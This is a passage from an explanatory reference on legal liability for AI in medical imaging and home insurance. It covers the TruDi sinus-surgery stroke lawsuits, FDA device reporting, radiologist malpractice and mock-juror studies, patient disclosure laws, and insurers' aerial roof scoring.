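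The number of reports a year rose roughly ninefold, but that doesn't show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so some of the rise could come from wider use. In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. A tracking or alignment fault would fit that description at least as well as a labelling fault. A fair comparison would need the number of operations, a record of which features were switched on, and the reports for similar systems without AI.

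Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any alleged injury. The company is right that such reports cannot establish causation, but they are still a good reason to investigate. Integra is better placed than anyone outside the company to publish usage figures.

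### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Both patients had a balloon sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Marc Dean operated on Erin Ralph in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that the operation injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. A clot formed and she had a stroke. Surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell, and more than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace.

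Dean also operated on Donna Fernihough on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough*. Her suit alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the procedure and that she had a stroke the same day. It also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent still set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. A court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

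The 80% figure is hard to interpret without that material. It might be the overlap between the software's outline of a structure and an expert's, in which case most of the disagreement could lie in a thin layer at the edge. Or it might be the share of structures that TruSeg labels correctly, which would mean one wrong label in five. Near an artery, the second would be much more alarming than the first. The figure is also an alleged target, and the finished software may have performed better or worse.

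Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Texas law generally protects a seller that did not make the product unless, for example, the seller helped design it or actually knew of the defect. Johnson & Johnson (2018) stated that Acclarent had developed TruDi in collaboration with Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company. That statement will make Acclarent's defense harder to sustain, though it doesn't show who designed the AI added three years later. Fernihough's case would not necessarily end if Acclarent won on this point, because she is also suing several manufacturers.

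Ralph tried to learn more about the AI before she sued. Texas allows a potential claimant to question a company under oath before filing a lawsuit if the likely benefit outweighs the burden. A trial judge granted her request, but an appeals court reversed that decision on 7 June 2024, two weeks before her deadline for suing. Justice Walker wrote in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024) that Ralph had only repeated the wording of the rule and had not explained why she needed the answers before filing. Acclarent had also offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier and saying whether the FDA had approved the addition. Ralph's lawyer wanted more information, including who had checked that the software was "not making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses".

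Yeary (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, welcomed the decision and argued that plaintiffs should commit to a lawsuit before they see a company's files. The rule protects companies from speculative searches, but someone injured by an AI product must pay for a complex lawsuit before finding out whether the AI was involved. The EU's new Product Liability Directive eases this problem by letting courts presume a defect in some circumstances.

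Ralph later sued in a state court in Dallas County. Fernihough's case is in federal court in Fort Worth, and Law360's *Kim M. Schmid*, a list of one lawyer's cases, dates it to 16 May 2025. In February 2026 a federal judge there urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve between themselves a dispute about access to evidence (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026). By early December no court appears to have ruled on whether AI contributed to either stroke.

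### What the patients have to prove

Each patient needs evidence about her own operation, whatever legal theory she uses. There are at least four possible explanations for an injury of this kind:

1. TruSeg or TruPath misread the scan, and the surgeon relied on the result.
2. The tracking or alignment was wrong, so the screen showed the instrument in the wrong place.
3. The display was accurate, but the surgeon misjudged the position or ignored a warning.
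4. The artery was injured in a way that neither better software nor better surgery would have prevented.

Only the first explanation involves the AI. To support it, a patient would have to show that the relevant feature was on, what it displayed and how that affected the surgeon's movements. Ralph's lawyer told the Texas court that Dean, according to his records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". That suggests Dean was disoriented, but it fits any of the first three explanations.

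An expert with the CT scan and the right software version could probably rerun TruSeg and compare its labels with the real anatomy. The recorded instrument positions would help test the second explanation. With a VLM, whose answers can vary between runs, the patient would depend much more on the hospital's records.

Texas is among the states that require plaintiffs claiming a design defect to prove that a safer alternative design was feasible and would not have substantially reduced the product's usefulness. Acclarent had sold TruDi without AI for three years, so the earlier version is an unusually obvious candidate. One of the suits alleges that the product "was arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI.

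The older version helps the patient's case only if it would have prevented the stroke. If the fault lay in the tracking, which both versions relied on, removing the AI would have made no difference. The patient would then have to identify a better tracking design, and the case would no longer be mainly about AI.

**Failure to warn.** The patient must show that the maker gave an inadequate warning about a risk and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. For prescription drugs and for devices that doctors use on patients, the maker usually has a duty to warn the doctor rather than the patient. This rule, called the *learned intermediary* doctrine, assumes that the doctor can weigh technical risks for a particular patient and pass on what matters. Acclarent could therefore meet its duty by warning surgeons properly, even if no patient learned that TruDi contained AI.

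The patient also has to show that a better warning would have led the surgeon to act differently, for example by switching off a feature or confirming the position another way. But Fernihough alleges that Dean told Acclarent about problems before the launch. If he did, he already knew of at least some of the risk, and the company can argue that another warning would have changed nothing. Her lawyers could reply that he knew of unresolved issues but not of the accuracy target or later injury reports.

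Dean also received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The patients could argue that these payments kept him from being the independent judge of risk that the doctrine assumes, though they don't show that he used the system improperly. An attorney for Dean told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

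Failure-to-warn cases can lead to large verdicts. In a hernia-mesh trial that did not involve AI, a patient's lawyer argued that Covidien had failed to warn doctors adequately about complications, according to Law360's *Covidien Hid Mesh Risks, Bellwether Jury Told As Trial Ends*. Law360's *Judge Will Reduce 'Shocking' $88M Mesh Bellwether Verdict* reports that the jury awarded an Alabama couple $88 million, but the judge said she would reduce the sum.

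A further difficulty is that software can change after a surgeon has learned to use it. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) lists the duty to warn after sale and the learned intermediary doctrine among the rules whose application to updated software is unsettled. A surgeon trained on TruDi in 2019 would have needed to know what the 2021 features did and how they could fail, and an advertisement that the product now contained AI would not have been enough.

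The allegations of an 80% target, a surgeon's warning and a rush to market matter most under a negligence theory, because they bear on whether Acclarent took reasonable care. Fernihough says the company "knew or should have known" that the AI made the system less reliable.

A jury could find that Acclarent tested the AI carelessly and still reject the claim if TruSeg had labelled the plaintiff's scan correctly. Whether the surgeon committed malpractice would be a separate question. The company can argue that he was responsible, and a jury may divide the blame.

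### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Ralph wanted answers before filing partly because she feared federal law would *pre-empt*, or override, her state-law claims. The federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. Under Supreme Court precedent, a jury verdict can impose such a requirement, because a company that has to pay for an unsafe design is under pressure to change it.

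Whether a claim survives depends mainly on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, claims over a pacemaker lead could proceed because 510(k) clearance does not create the device-specific federal requirements that trigger pre-emption (Crowell & Moring, *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch*, 2008).

The balloon catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* had premarket approval, so its maker could not change the design significantly without the FDA's permission. The Court held that a state jury could not require a different design. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims that a maker broke the FDA's requirements, for example by manufacturing a device differently from the approved design.

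Ralph's fear was probably exaggerated. The FDA's recall record for TruDi links to 510(k) clearances originally sought by Biosense Webster, so the system falls under *Lohr*. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy FDA rules by citing earlier products that had no AI. Allowing such suits makes sense because, if the FDA has only compared a new product with an older one, it has not decided that the AI is the safest reasonable design.

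The law is less certain for VLMs that draft X-ray reports. If the first one reaches the market through De Novo classification, makers could argue that a special control, if specific enough, overrides state-law claims based on a duty to give a different warning. A required warning about missed findings is one example of such a control.

Even without pre-emption, a claim can fail because of how a lawyer drafted it. In July 2026 a Mississippi federal judge dismissed some claims against the maker of another surgical navigation system but allowed the injured man to amend his complaint (Mealey's, *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment*, 2026).

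### How an injury report reaches the FDA

Under federal rules, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily, and the FDA publishes most device reports in a searchable database.

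These rules work best when a failure is visible, as when a pump stops or a catheter breaks. A perception error can drop out at several points. Suppose a detector overlooks a small collapsed lung on an X-ray and the radiologist misses it too:

1. Someone has to discover the error. The output looks like any other "nothing found" result, and the patient may get a correct diagnosis days later at another hospital.
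2. That person has to connect the error with the software. The second hospital may not know that the first one used any.
3. Someone has to decide that the event is reportable. If the radiologist had noticed the lung in time, the hospital would have had no duty to report the software's mistake.
4. The manufacturer has to decide whether the miss was a malfunction, which the rules define as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A miss within the detector's advertised error rate may not count.

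The fourth step is especially difficult for VLMs. A maker that has never specified how often its model may invent or omit a particular finding has no clear standard for deciding which errors to report. The FDA could improve the data considerably by requiring makers to define reportable perception errors in advance, including errors that a professional caught before they did harm.

The FDA warns that the reports it does receive often lack detail, that it redacts some information to protect trade secrets, and that several reports can describe one event. The reports also don't include the total number of times a device was used, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

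### Sonio Detect and the 1,401 reports

One report did clearly describe a perception error. In June 2025 someone told the FDA that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse fetal ultrasound images, "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report does not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue, nor has the FDA requested any action".

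Sonio Detect is also not a VLM. Users are relatively likely to notice the kind of error alleged, because a trained person can immediately compare the label with the image. An overlooked abnormality would be much harder to spot. The complaint, as Reuters quotes it, doesn't give the number of affected scans or the structures involved, so readers can't tell from it whether the error was rare or common. The owner's reply doesn't settle that question either, because the FDA's silence is not a finding that the labels were correct.

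Reuters searched for reports about the 1,357 products on the FDA's list of AI devices and found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Neither number is a count of AI errors, because the 115 can include ordinary software bugs and the rest may include perception errors that the person reporting did not recognise. The FDA's list is also incomplete.

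Reports can exaggerate a problem as well as miss one. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors, which read heart signals rather than images, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its review shows why it matters to keep the original recording or image, without which nobody can check whether a report is right.

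The FDA also has fewer specialists to follow up such signals. Current and former employees told Reuters that the unit that tested AI imaging devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. A health department spokesperson said the agency applied the same rigorous standards as before and was continuing to recruit.

### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence of a problem than a single report, because it means a company has decided to correct or remove a product. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined recalls of FDA-authorised AI devices in a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. According to Reuters, they linked 60 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, which Reuters reports was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

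The 43% is the share of recalls that happened within a year, not the share of AI devices recalled in that time. A recall of an AI device may also be due to a cable, a battery or an ordinary software bug rather than its AI. Still, the early timing suggests that review before sale misses faults that show up in use. This supports the FDA's reluctance to let radiology companies skip that review, as well as close monitoring in a product's first year.

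The FDA's database lists a Class 2 recall of TruDi's software from September 2023. Class 2 covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or carry a remote risk of serious harm. Ralph's lawyer told the court in 2024 that there had been a voluntary recall with little explanation, possibly referring to this one. The recall concerned software for use with the TruDi Curette, a scraping instrument, but both patients had balloon procedures. To use the recall as evidence, they would have to show that the same fault could have affected their operations.

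## When a radiologist and an AI disagree: malpractice and telling the patient

A patient who sues a radiologist for overlooking a tumour or a bleed usually claims malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. Many hospitals now run AI detectors on their scans, so the evidence may include an AI result, stored with the radiologist's report, that can help either side.

### The standard of care

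In a malpractice case, the standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, each side hires medical experts to describe what competent colleagues do, and a jury usually decides whom to believe. German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion is often decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

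Missing a finding isn't always negligent, because competent radiologists miss things too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* explains that jurors find this hard to accept because lay people can also see a spot on an X-ray once someone has pointed it out. An AI alert weakens the radiologist's position, since it suggests that the spot was detectable before anyone knew what would happen to the patient. Some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so the patient's lawyer may be able to show the jury the alert.

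Much of the early legal writing on medical AI was about treatment. A doctor who gives the standard treatment is usually safe from liability, whatever the software recommended. Radiologists have no equivalent protection, because no guideline specifies what a particular scan shows. The court must decide whether a competent radiologist would have reported the finding, and the AI's output is only one piece of evidence.

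| | Radiologist follows the AI | Radiologist overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI correctly flags disease | Normally no claim | Missed disease. The radiologist is the main target, and the hospital may share liability |
| AI correctly finds nothing | Normally no claim | Needless tests or treatment. The radiologist is the main target |
| AI misses disease | Missed disease. The radiologist is still exposed, and the hospital and the maker may be too | Normally no claim |
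| AI raises a false alarm | Needless tests or treatment. The radiologist, the hospital and the maker may all be exposed | Normally no claim |

Hospitals are liable for the negligence of their employees, and often for that of outside doctors they present as their own staff. A hospital can also be directly at fault, for example if it bought an AI system without checking that it worked on images from its own scanners. A claim against the AI's maker is much harder when the AI was right, because the patient would have to show some other defect, such as an alert that was too easy to overlook.

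If AI becomes clearly better than radiologists at some task, overriding it could become negligent. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use superior machines. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average performance is not enough to justify such a requirement. Writing about English law, she points out that overall gains can hide harm to minority groups. She argues that doctors should have to rely on a system only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its outputs. American courts need not follow her, but her argument also fits the American standard, which judges doctors by what they could reasonably have known at the time.

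### No ruling yet on a missed finding

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a radiologist was negligent over a finding that imaging AI had caught or missed. Experts say there are few established precedents in radiology (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

One pending case may come close to this situation. In July 2023, Sean Clifford had a full-body MRI from Prenuvo, a company that sells such scans directly to the public. He alleges that the radiologist, William Weiner, overlooked a narrowed artery in Clifford's brain and that a correct reading would have prevented the stroke he had in March 2024. Prenuvo has denied the allegations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

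The main published ruling, New York Supreme Court's *Clifford v Weiner* (2025), doesn't mention AI, although The Independent called the scan "AI-assisted". Judge John Kelley decided only that a clause in Prenuvo's patient agreement choosing California law covers the contract claim but not the malpractice claim. This matters to Clifford partly because California caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases and New York does not. The case would be relevant to AI only if the evidence showed which software processed the scan and whether it marked the artery.

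In an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). If other courts accept similar clauses for imaging software, radiologists and hospitals will carry more of the risk. In October, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, published a liability framework that targets another kind of contract term, vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's legal losses.

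### What mock jurors decided

Without court rulings, the best evidence on how juries might react comes from two experiments led by Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 U.S. adults judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, according to 2 Minute Medicine. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, who suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

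The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned the AI's error rates or did not.

In the second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, all 282 participants read the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan. Half read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The rest read that the radiologist interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it. Both times the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

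Participants had to say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, after reading that this means using the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows how many sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. Its figures come from Garris (2025) in *Fault Lines*, Bettelheim, and the abstract of the second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

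| Study | What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed; participants knew its false omission rate | about 33% |
| 2025 | AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026 | AI flagged the bleed; one reading | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| 2026 | AI flagged the bleed; two readings | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

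Participants were therefore about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overridden an AI alert than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when no AI was used, a small difference that chance could explain. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when it had missed it. Bernstein explained in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly overridden an alert.

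Reading the scan twice brought the result back to roughly where it was without AI. The 22-point difference between one reading and two is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002), but with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The radiologist who read twice both looked more often and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and either could have impressed the jurors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, which seems an odd explanation because the radiologist in the story disagreed with it. Jurors may simply have thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care.

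Neither experiment can predict verdicts. Real jurors hear rival experts and deliberate, and they must also decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Most malpractice cases settle, which is one reason the researchers used a hypothetical case, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The percentages are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating a defendant's chances, though they may still affect settlements if lawyers believe them.

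Research suggests that American jurors aren't the only people who penalize doctors for overriding AI. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice that matched standard care. On a seven-point scale, the German doctors gave an average of 6.03 for accepting it and 5.31 for rejecting it. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts. But the case involved no image, and rejecting the advice also meant departing from standard treatment. The scenario came from an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which has the same limits.

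### Why an error rate changes the verdict

A juror who hears only that the AI flagged a bleed and that the patient had one may conclude that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. But in the screening example at the start of this reference, about 92% of alerts were false (the false discovery rate). Before looking at the scan, a radiologist would have had reason to give an alert about an 8% chance of being right, and would have overridden alerts as a normal part of the job.

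The false omission rate helps the radiologist for a different reason. In the same example, only 1 in 892 of the AI's all-clears was wrong. If the AI rarely misses disease but missed it this time, the abnormality was probably hard to see, and a competent radiologist could have missed it too.

Bernstein gave Garris a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" and have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn otherwise. If he is right, telling jurors almost any error rate should help the defence. If jurors are reasoning about probabilities, a low false discovery rate should hurt a radiologist who overrode an alert, because a rate of 5% means that 19 out of 20 alerts are correct. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving different jurors different rates.

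If a detector gave this particular alert a very high confidence score, the patient's lawyer can also reasonably reply that the chance it was right may have been far above the 8% average. VLMs usually give no such score for a single sentence, so both sides would have to argue from the average. Even a high false discovery rate doesn't excuse carelessness, because a reasonable radiologist examines the flagged area every time when a missed bleed can kill.

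Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both experiments, expects evidence about a program's strengths and weaknesses to be relevant in court, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). If a hospital keeps no figures on the program's performance, its radiologists can't use this defence. The maker's published sensitivity and specificity are only a partial substitute, because they don't give the false discovery rate among the hospital's own patients.

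Hospitals can estimate that rate fairly easily by following up a sample of alerts. The false omission rate is harder to estimate. If one all-clear in 892 is wrong, a hospital would need to recheck many thousands to get a precise figure. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their data.

A hospital that doesn't collect figures such as the false omission rate takes a legal risk, because a patient can argue that a careful hospital would have checked. Its lawyers might still prefer that it didn't collect them, since a high rate would be damaging if the hospital had known about it and carried on. Berz adds that English courts can draw unfavourable conclusions when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. That principle applies most clearly to deleted records, such as the AI's output for the patient's scan, and less clearly to statistics that nobody compiled.

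### How good a safeguard is the radiologist?

Makers and regulators rely on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), tested how well this works. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

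This was an experiment in which no patient depended on the readers' answers, and the software suggested a category rather than writing a report. Even so, a drop this large among experienced radiologists makes it hard to rely on a doctor's review as a safeguard. Hospitals could test for the problem locally using the design in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Radiologists in that study reviewed another reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women and knew only half the time whether that reader was a person or an AI. Comparing the two halves shows whether radiologists defer to AI in particular or to any earlier opinion.

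A radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong all-clear because of automation bias has made a predictable error, but the standard of care still requires independent judgement. The hospital that set up the workflow may have made the error more likely, for instance by allowing too little time per scan. A patient could use research on automation bias to argue that the hospital, as well as the radiologist, was negligent.

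Reading the images first without the AI should in theory reduce the bias, though the mock-jury experiment didn't measure accuracy. It also takes longer, which is a bigger problem with report-drafting VLMs because they save time by giving the radiologist a draft to start from. A radiologist who has to form an opinion before opening the draft will lose some of that saving. The radiologist would also need to record that first opinion, which could hurt the defence if they had initially seen the abnormality and then changed the report to match the AI.

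Fear of lawsuits has the opposite effect. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too severe. This caution leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients.

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that then causes harm. The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit, but it has a reasonable point about control, since radiologists often can't choose or inspect the software. However, if the maker's instructions require an independent review, a radiologist who accepted the output too readily arguably did not use the product as intended. The protection might then fail in the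 cases that automation bias causes. If it did apply there, doctors would have less reason to check the output.

### Laws on telling patients

Texas passed two laws in 2025 that require notice of AI use, and both are in force. Senate Bill 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. The wording is broad enough to cover both detectors and VLMs. Patients may never meet the radiologist who has to tell them, so the notice will probably appear on a hospital form.

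Since 1 January 2026, House Bill 149 has required a provider that uses AI in a health service or treatment to disclose this by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The clause refers back to a duty on government agencies to tell people that they are interacting with AI, so a private clinic could argue that the clause doesn't cover it, or that a patient doesn't interact with a detector running in the background. The state attorney general enforces both laws, and neither expressly lets a patient sue over a missing notice.

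California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to label messages to patients about their clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover a detector that only marks an image, or a VLM's draft that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A radiologist who reviews and signs an AI-drafted report therefore need not tell the patient about the AI. Texas requires both review and notice, and the mammography results favour that approach.

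Some other state laws on health AI don't cover image reading. Illinois restricts AI in therapy, and Oregon bars AI from using protected titles such as "nurse", according to AJMC's FAQs.

The closest federal rule is 45 CFR 92.210, which bars hospitals and other health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through any tool that supports clinical decisions, including detectors and VLMs. It covers discrimination on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since 1 May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

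That second duty fits image reading poorly. A chest X-ray model may use only pixels as input and still miss more disease in women than in men. Since sex isn't one of its listed inputs, the hospital might have no duty to look for the problem, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule also doesn't require anyone to tell the patient that AI was involved.

### Does informed consent require disclosure?

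Where no statute requires notice, a patient might rely on informed consent, the doctrine that doctors must explain the important risks and alternatives before treatment. Many American states judge importance by what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others judge it by what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Berz describes a patient-centred test in English law. A patient could argue that a reasonable person would want to know that software with a known tendency to miss small bleeds will help read the scan.

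The argument faces several obstacles. Doctors don't normally list the tools and colleagues they consult, and consent law developed around operations and other physical treatment. New York limits informed-consent claims to treatment and to diagnostic procedures that invade the body, which may be a problem for Clifford, whose lawsuit includes such a claim. Causation is harder still to prove, because the patient must show that he or she would have refused the AI and that refusing would have prevented the harm, but a radiologist working alone might have missed the same bleed.

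The case for disclosure is stronger when the AI does more than assist. If software clears some scans without a radiologist looking at them, patients are getting a different service from the one most people expect. The same is true when a hospital knows that a tool performs poorly for patients like the one being scanned. In both situations, telling patients could lead them to ask for a human reading, which is a realistic alternative.

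Critics of routine notice argue that a line on an admission form soon becomes meaningless if every scan involves AI, and that it may frighten people away from a useful tool. Both points have some merit, and the Texas laws don't require hospitals to offer a reading without AI to patients who object. But with even a bare notice, a patient who later learns of a missed diagnosis will know to ask for the AI's output before the hospital deletes it.

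Telling patients when the radiologist and the AI disagreed would be more informative but also more troublesome. In the screening example, even if the radiologist correctly dismissed every false alarm, 99 healthy people would be told that the AI had flagged possible disease. Many would want another scan. The hospital could ease their worry by adding that about 92% of such alerts are false, if it had measured the rate.

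## Home insurers' aerial photographs and photo-based claims

Homeowners may first learn that an insurer has pictures of their roof when it refuses to renew their policy (*nonrenewal*). If a policy lapses, the mortgage lender can insure the house at the owner's expense, usually at a higher price and with less coverage, according to KUT News' *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* (2025).

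The systems that score roofs are detectors or similar models that output ratings, not VLMs. Most state rules on these systems govern the photograph or the insurer's decision, so they would apply equally to a VLM that described the roof in words. The EU's AI Act has no close equivalent, and its high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not property insurance.

### From aerial photograph to nonrenewal

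Roof scoring usually works like this:

1. An aircraft, drone or satellite photographs the neighbourhood. Insurers typically buy the pictures from a vendor such as CAPE Analytics or Nearmap.
2. The vendor or the insurer matches part of the picture to the insured address, usually with a map of property boundaries.
3. A vision model looks for visible problems, such as missing shingles, mould or overhanging branches, and turns them into a condition score.
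4. The insurer applies its underwriting guidelines, which are its rules on whom to cover and on what terms. A poor score can lead to an inspection, a demand for repairs or a nonrenewal.

Scores can also affect how an insurer sorts claims after a storm, according to Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026). Insurers differ in how much they leave to the software. Liberty Mutual said in The San Francisco Standard's *Roof wars* that it has a person review each case and does not automate underwriting decisions.

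### The wrong house, an old picture, a harmless stain

In 2023 Nationwide, which uses CAPE's images and software, told a homeowner in Austin that an aerial photograph showed the house's year-old roof in "poor condition". The owner found out the house was no longer insured when the mortgage company sent a bill, and later owed the lender $156 for a month without insurance. After the state's insurance department questioned Nationwide, the company said an employee had looked at "the wrong aerial report" and that the correct one would not have justified any action. KUT News could not find out whether the wrong report showed an old photograph or a different house.

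In Santa Cruz, Sarah Burdick received a photograph of her neighbour's roof. Both mistakes happened when a person or system matched a picture to the wrong customer, so a better vision model would not have prevented them. The model may have scored the neighbour's roof correctly.

Old pictures cause a similar problem. Nichole Brink, a former Farmers Insurance agent, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was dropping customers over images two or three years old. In one case, she said, it had flagged a house for overhanging branches that were actually shadows. In her account, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *Residential property insurance images* (2026), she does not say whether software or a person misread the shadows.

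Stains are harder to classify. State Farm told a homeowner near Galveston to replace a roof that a roofing company said only needed a thorough scrubbing. Evan Phillippe of Alameda lost his policy over "algae/mildew/mold/moss". A model can correctly detect a dark streak on such a roof, but it is an error to treat the streak as evidence that the roof will leak. That error may come as much from the insurer's guidelines as from the model. DroneXL's *Dropped via Drone* reports that models have also mistaken skylights and solar panels for damage, but gives no details of particular houses.

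Proving that a roof is sound costs money. Adam Tow had four contractors inspect a roof that Liberty Mutual had rated as poor, and all of them found it in good shape. One Bay Area company charges at least $685 for an inspection and report. Tim Beloney paid $4,000 to resurface a roof less than two years old so he could keep his policy. Edward Barbera paid a drone photographer $200 for close-up pictures, and his broker reinstated his policy within an hour of receiving them.

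Texas homeowners had filed at least a dozen complaints about aerial images since 2023, and The San Francisco Standard spoke to more than 25 people with nonrenewal notices. These stories can't show how often insurers get roofs wrong, because people whose insurers correctly spotted a rotten roof have little reason to call a reporter. One of the Texas cases looks like a success. Travelers sent Tracy Gartenmann two photographs showing trees too close to her roof and gave her two months to trim them, and she spent $3,000 on pruning and kept her coverage. The owner near Galveston asked repeatedly for the pictures, but State Farm answered that it was not required to provide inspection reports and renewed the policy only after the state got involved.

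### What vendors claim and what insurers gain

Vendors advertise how many homes they cover, and one claims to reach 99.6% of the US population, but coverage doesn't measure how often their scores are right. The most useful public evidence on accuracy comes from a CAPE manual that an insurer filed with Texas regulators in 2024 and KUT News found in the state's database. The manual calls roof scoring a "low-cost" alternative to inspections. It also states that drive-by or on-site inspections typically analyze minor defects in more detail, and that only they are sure to reflect the roof's current condition.

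The manual seems to describe an older version of CAPE's technology, though KUT News reports that insurers still use it. The manual gives a general comparison rather than an error rate, but it could still be useful to a homeowner's lawyer. An insurer that filed it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to doubt a score when the customer sent in a contractor's report that contradicted the score.

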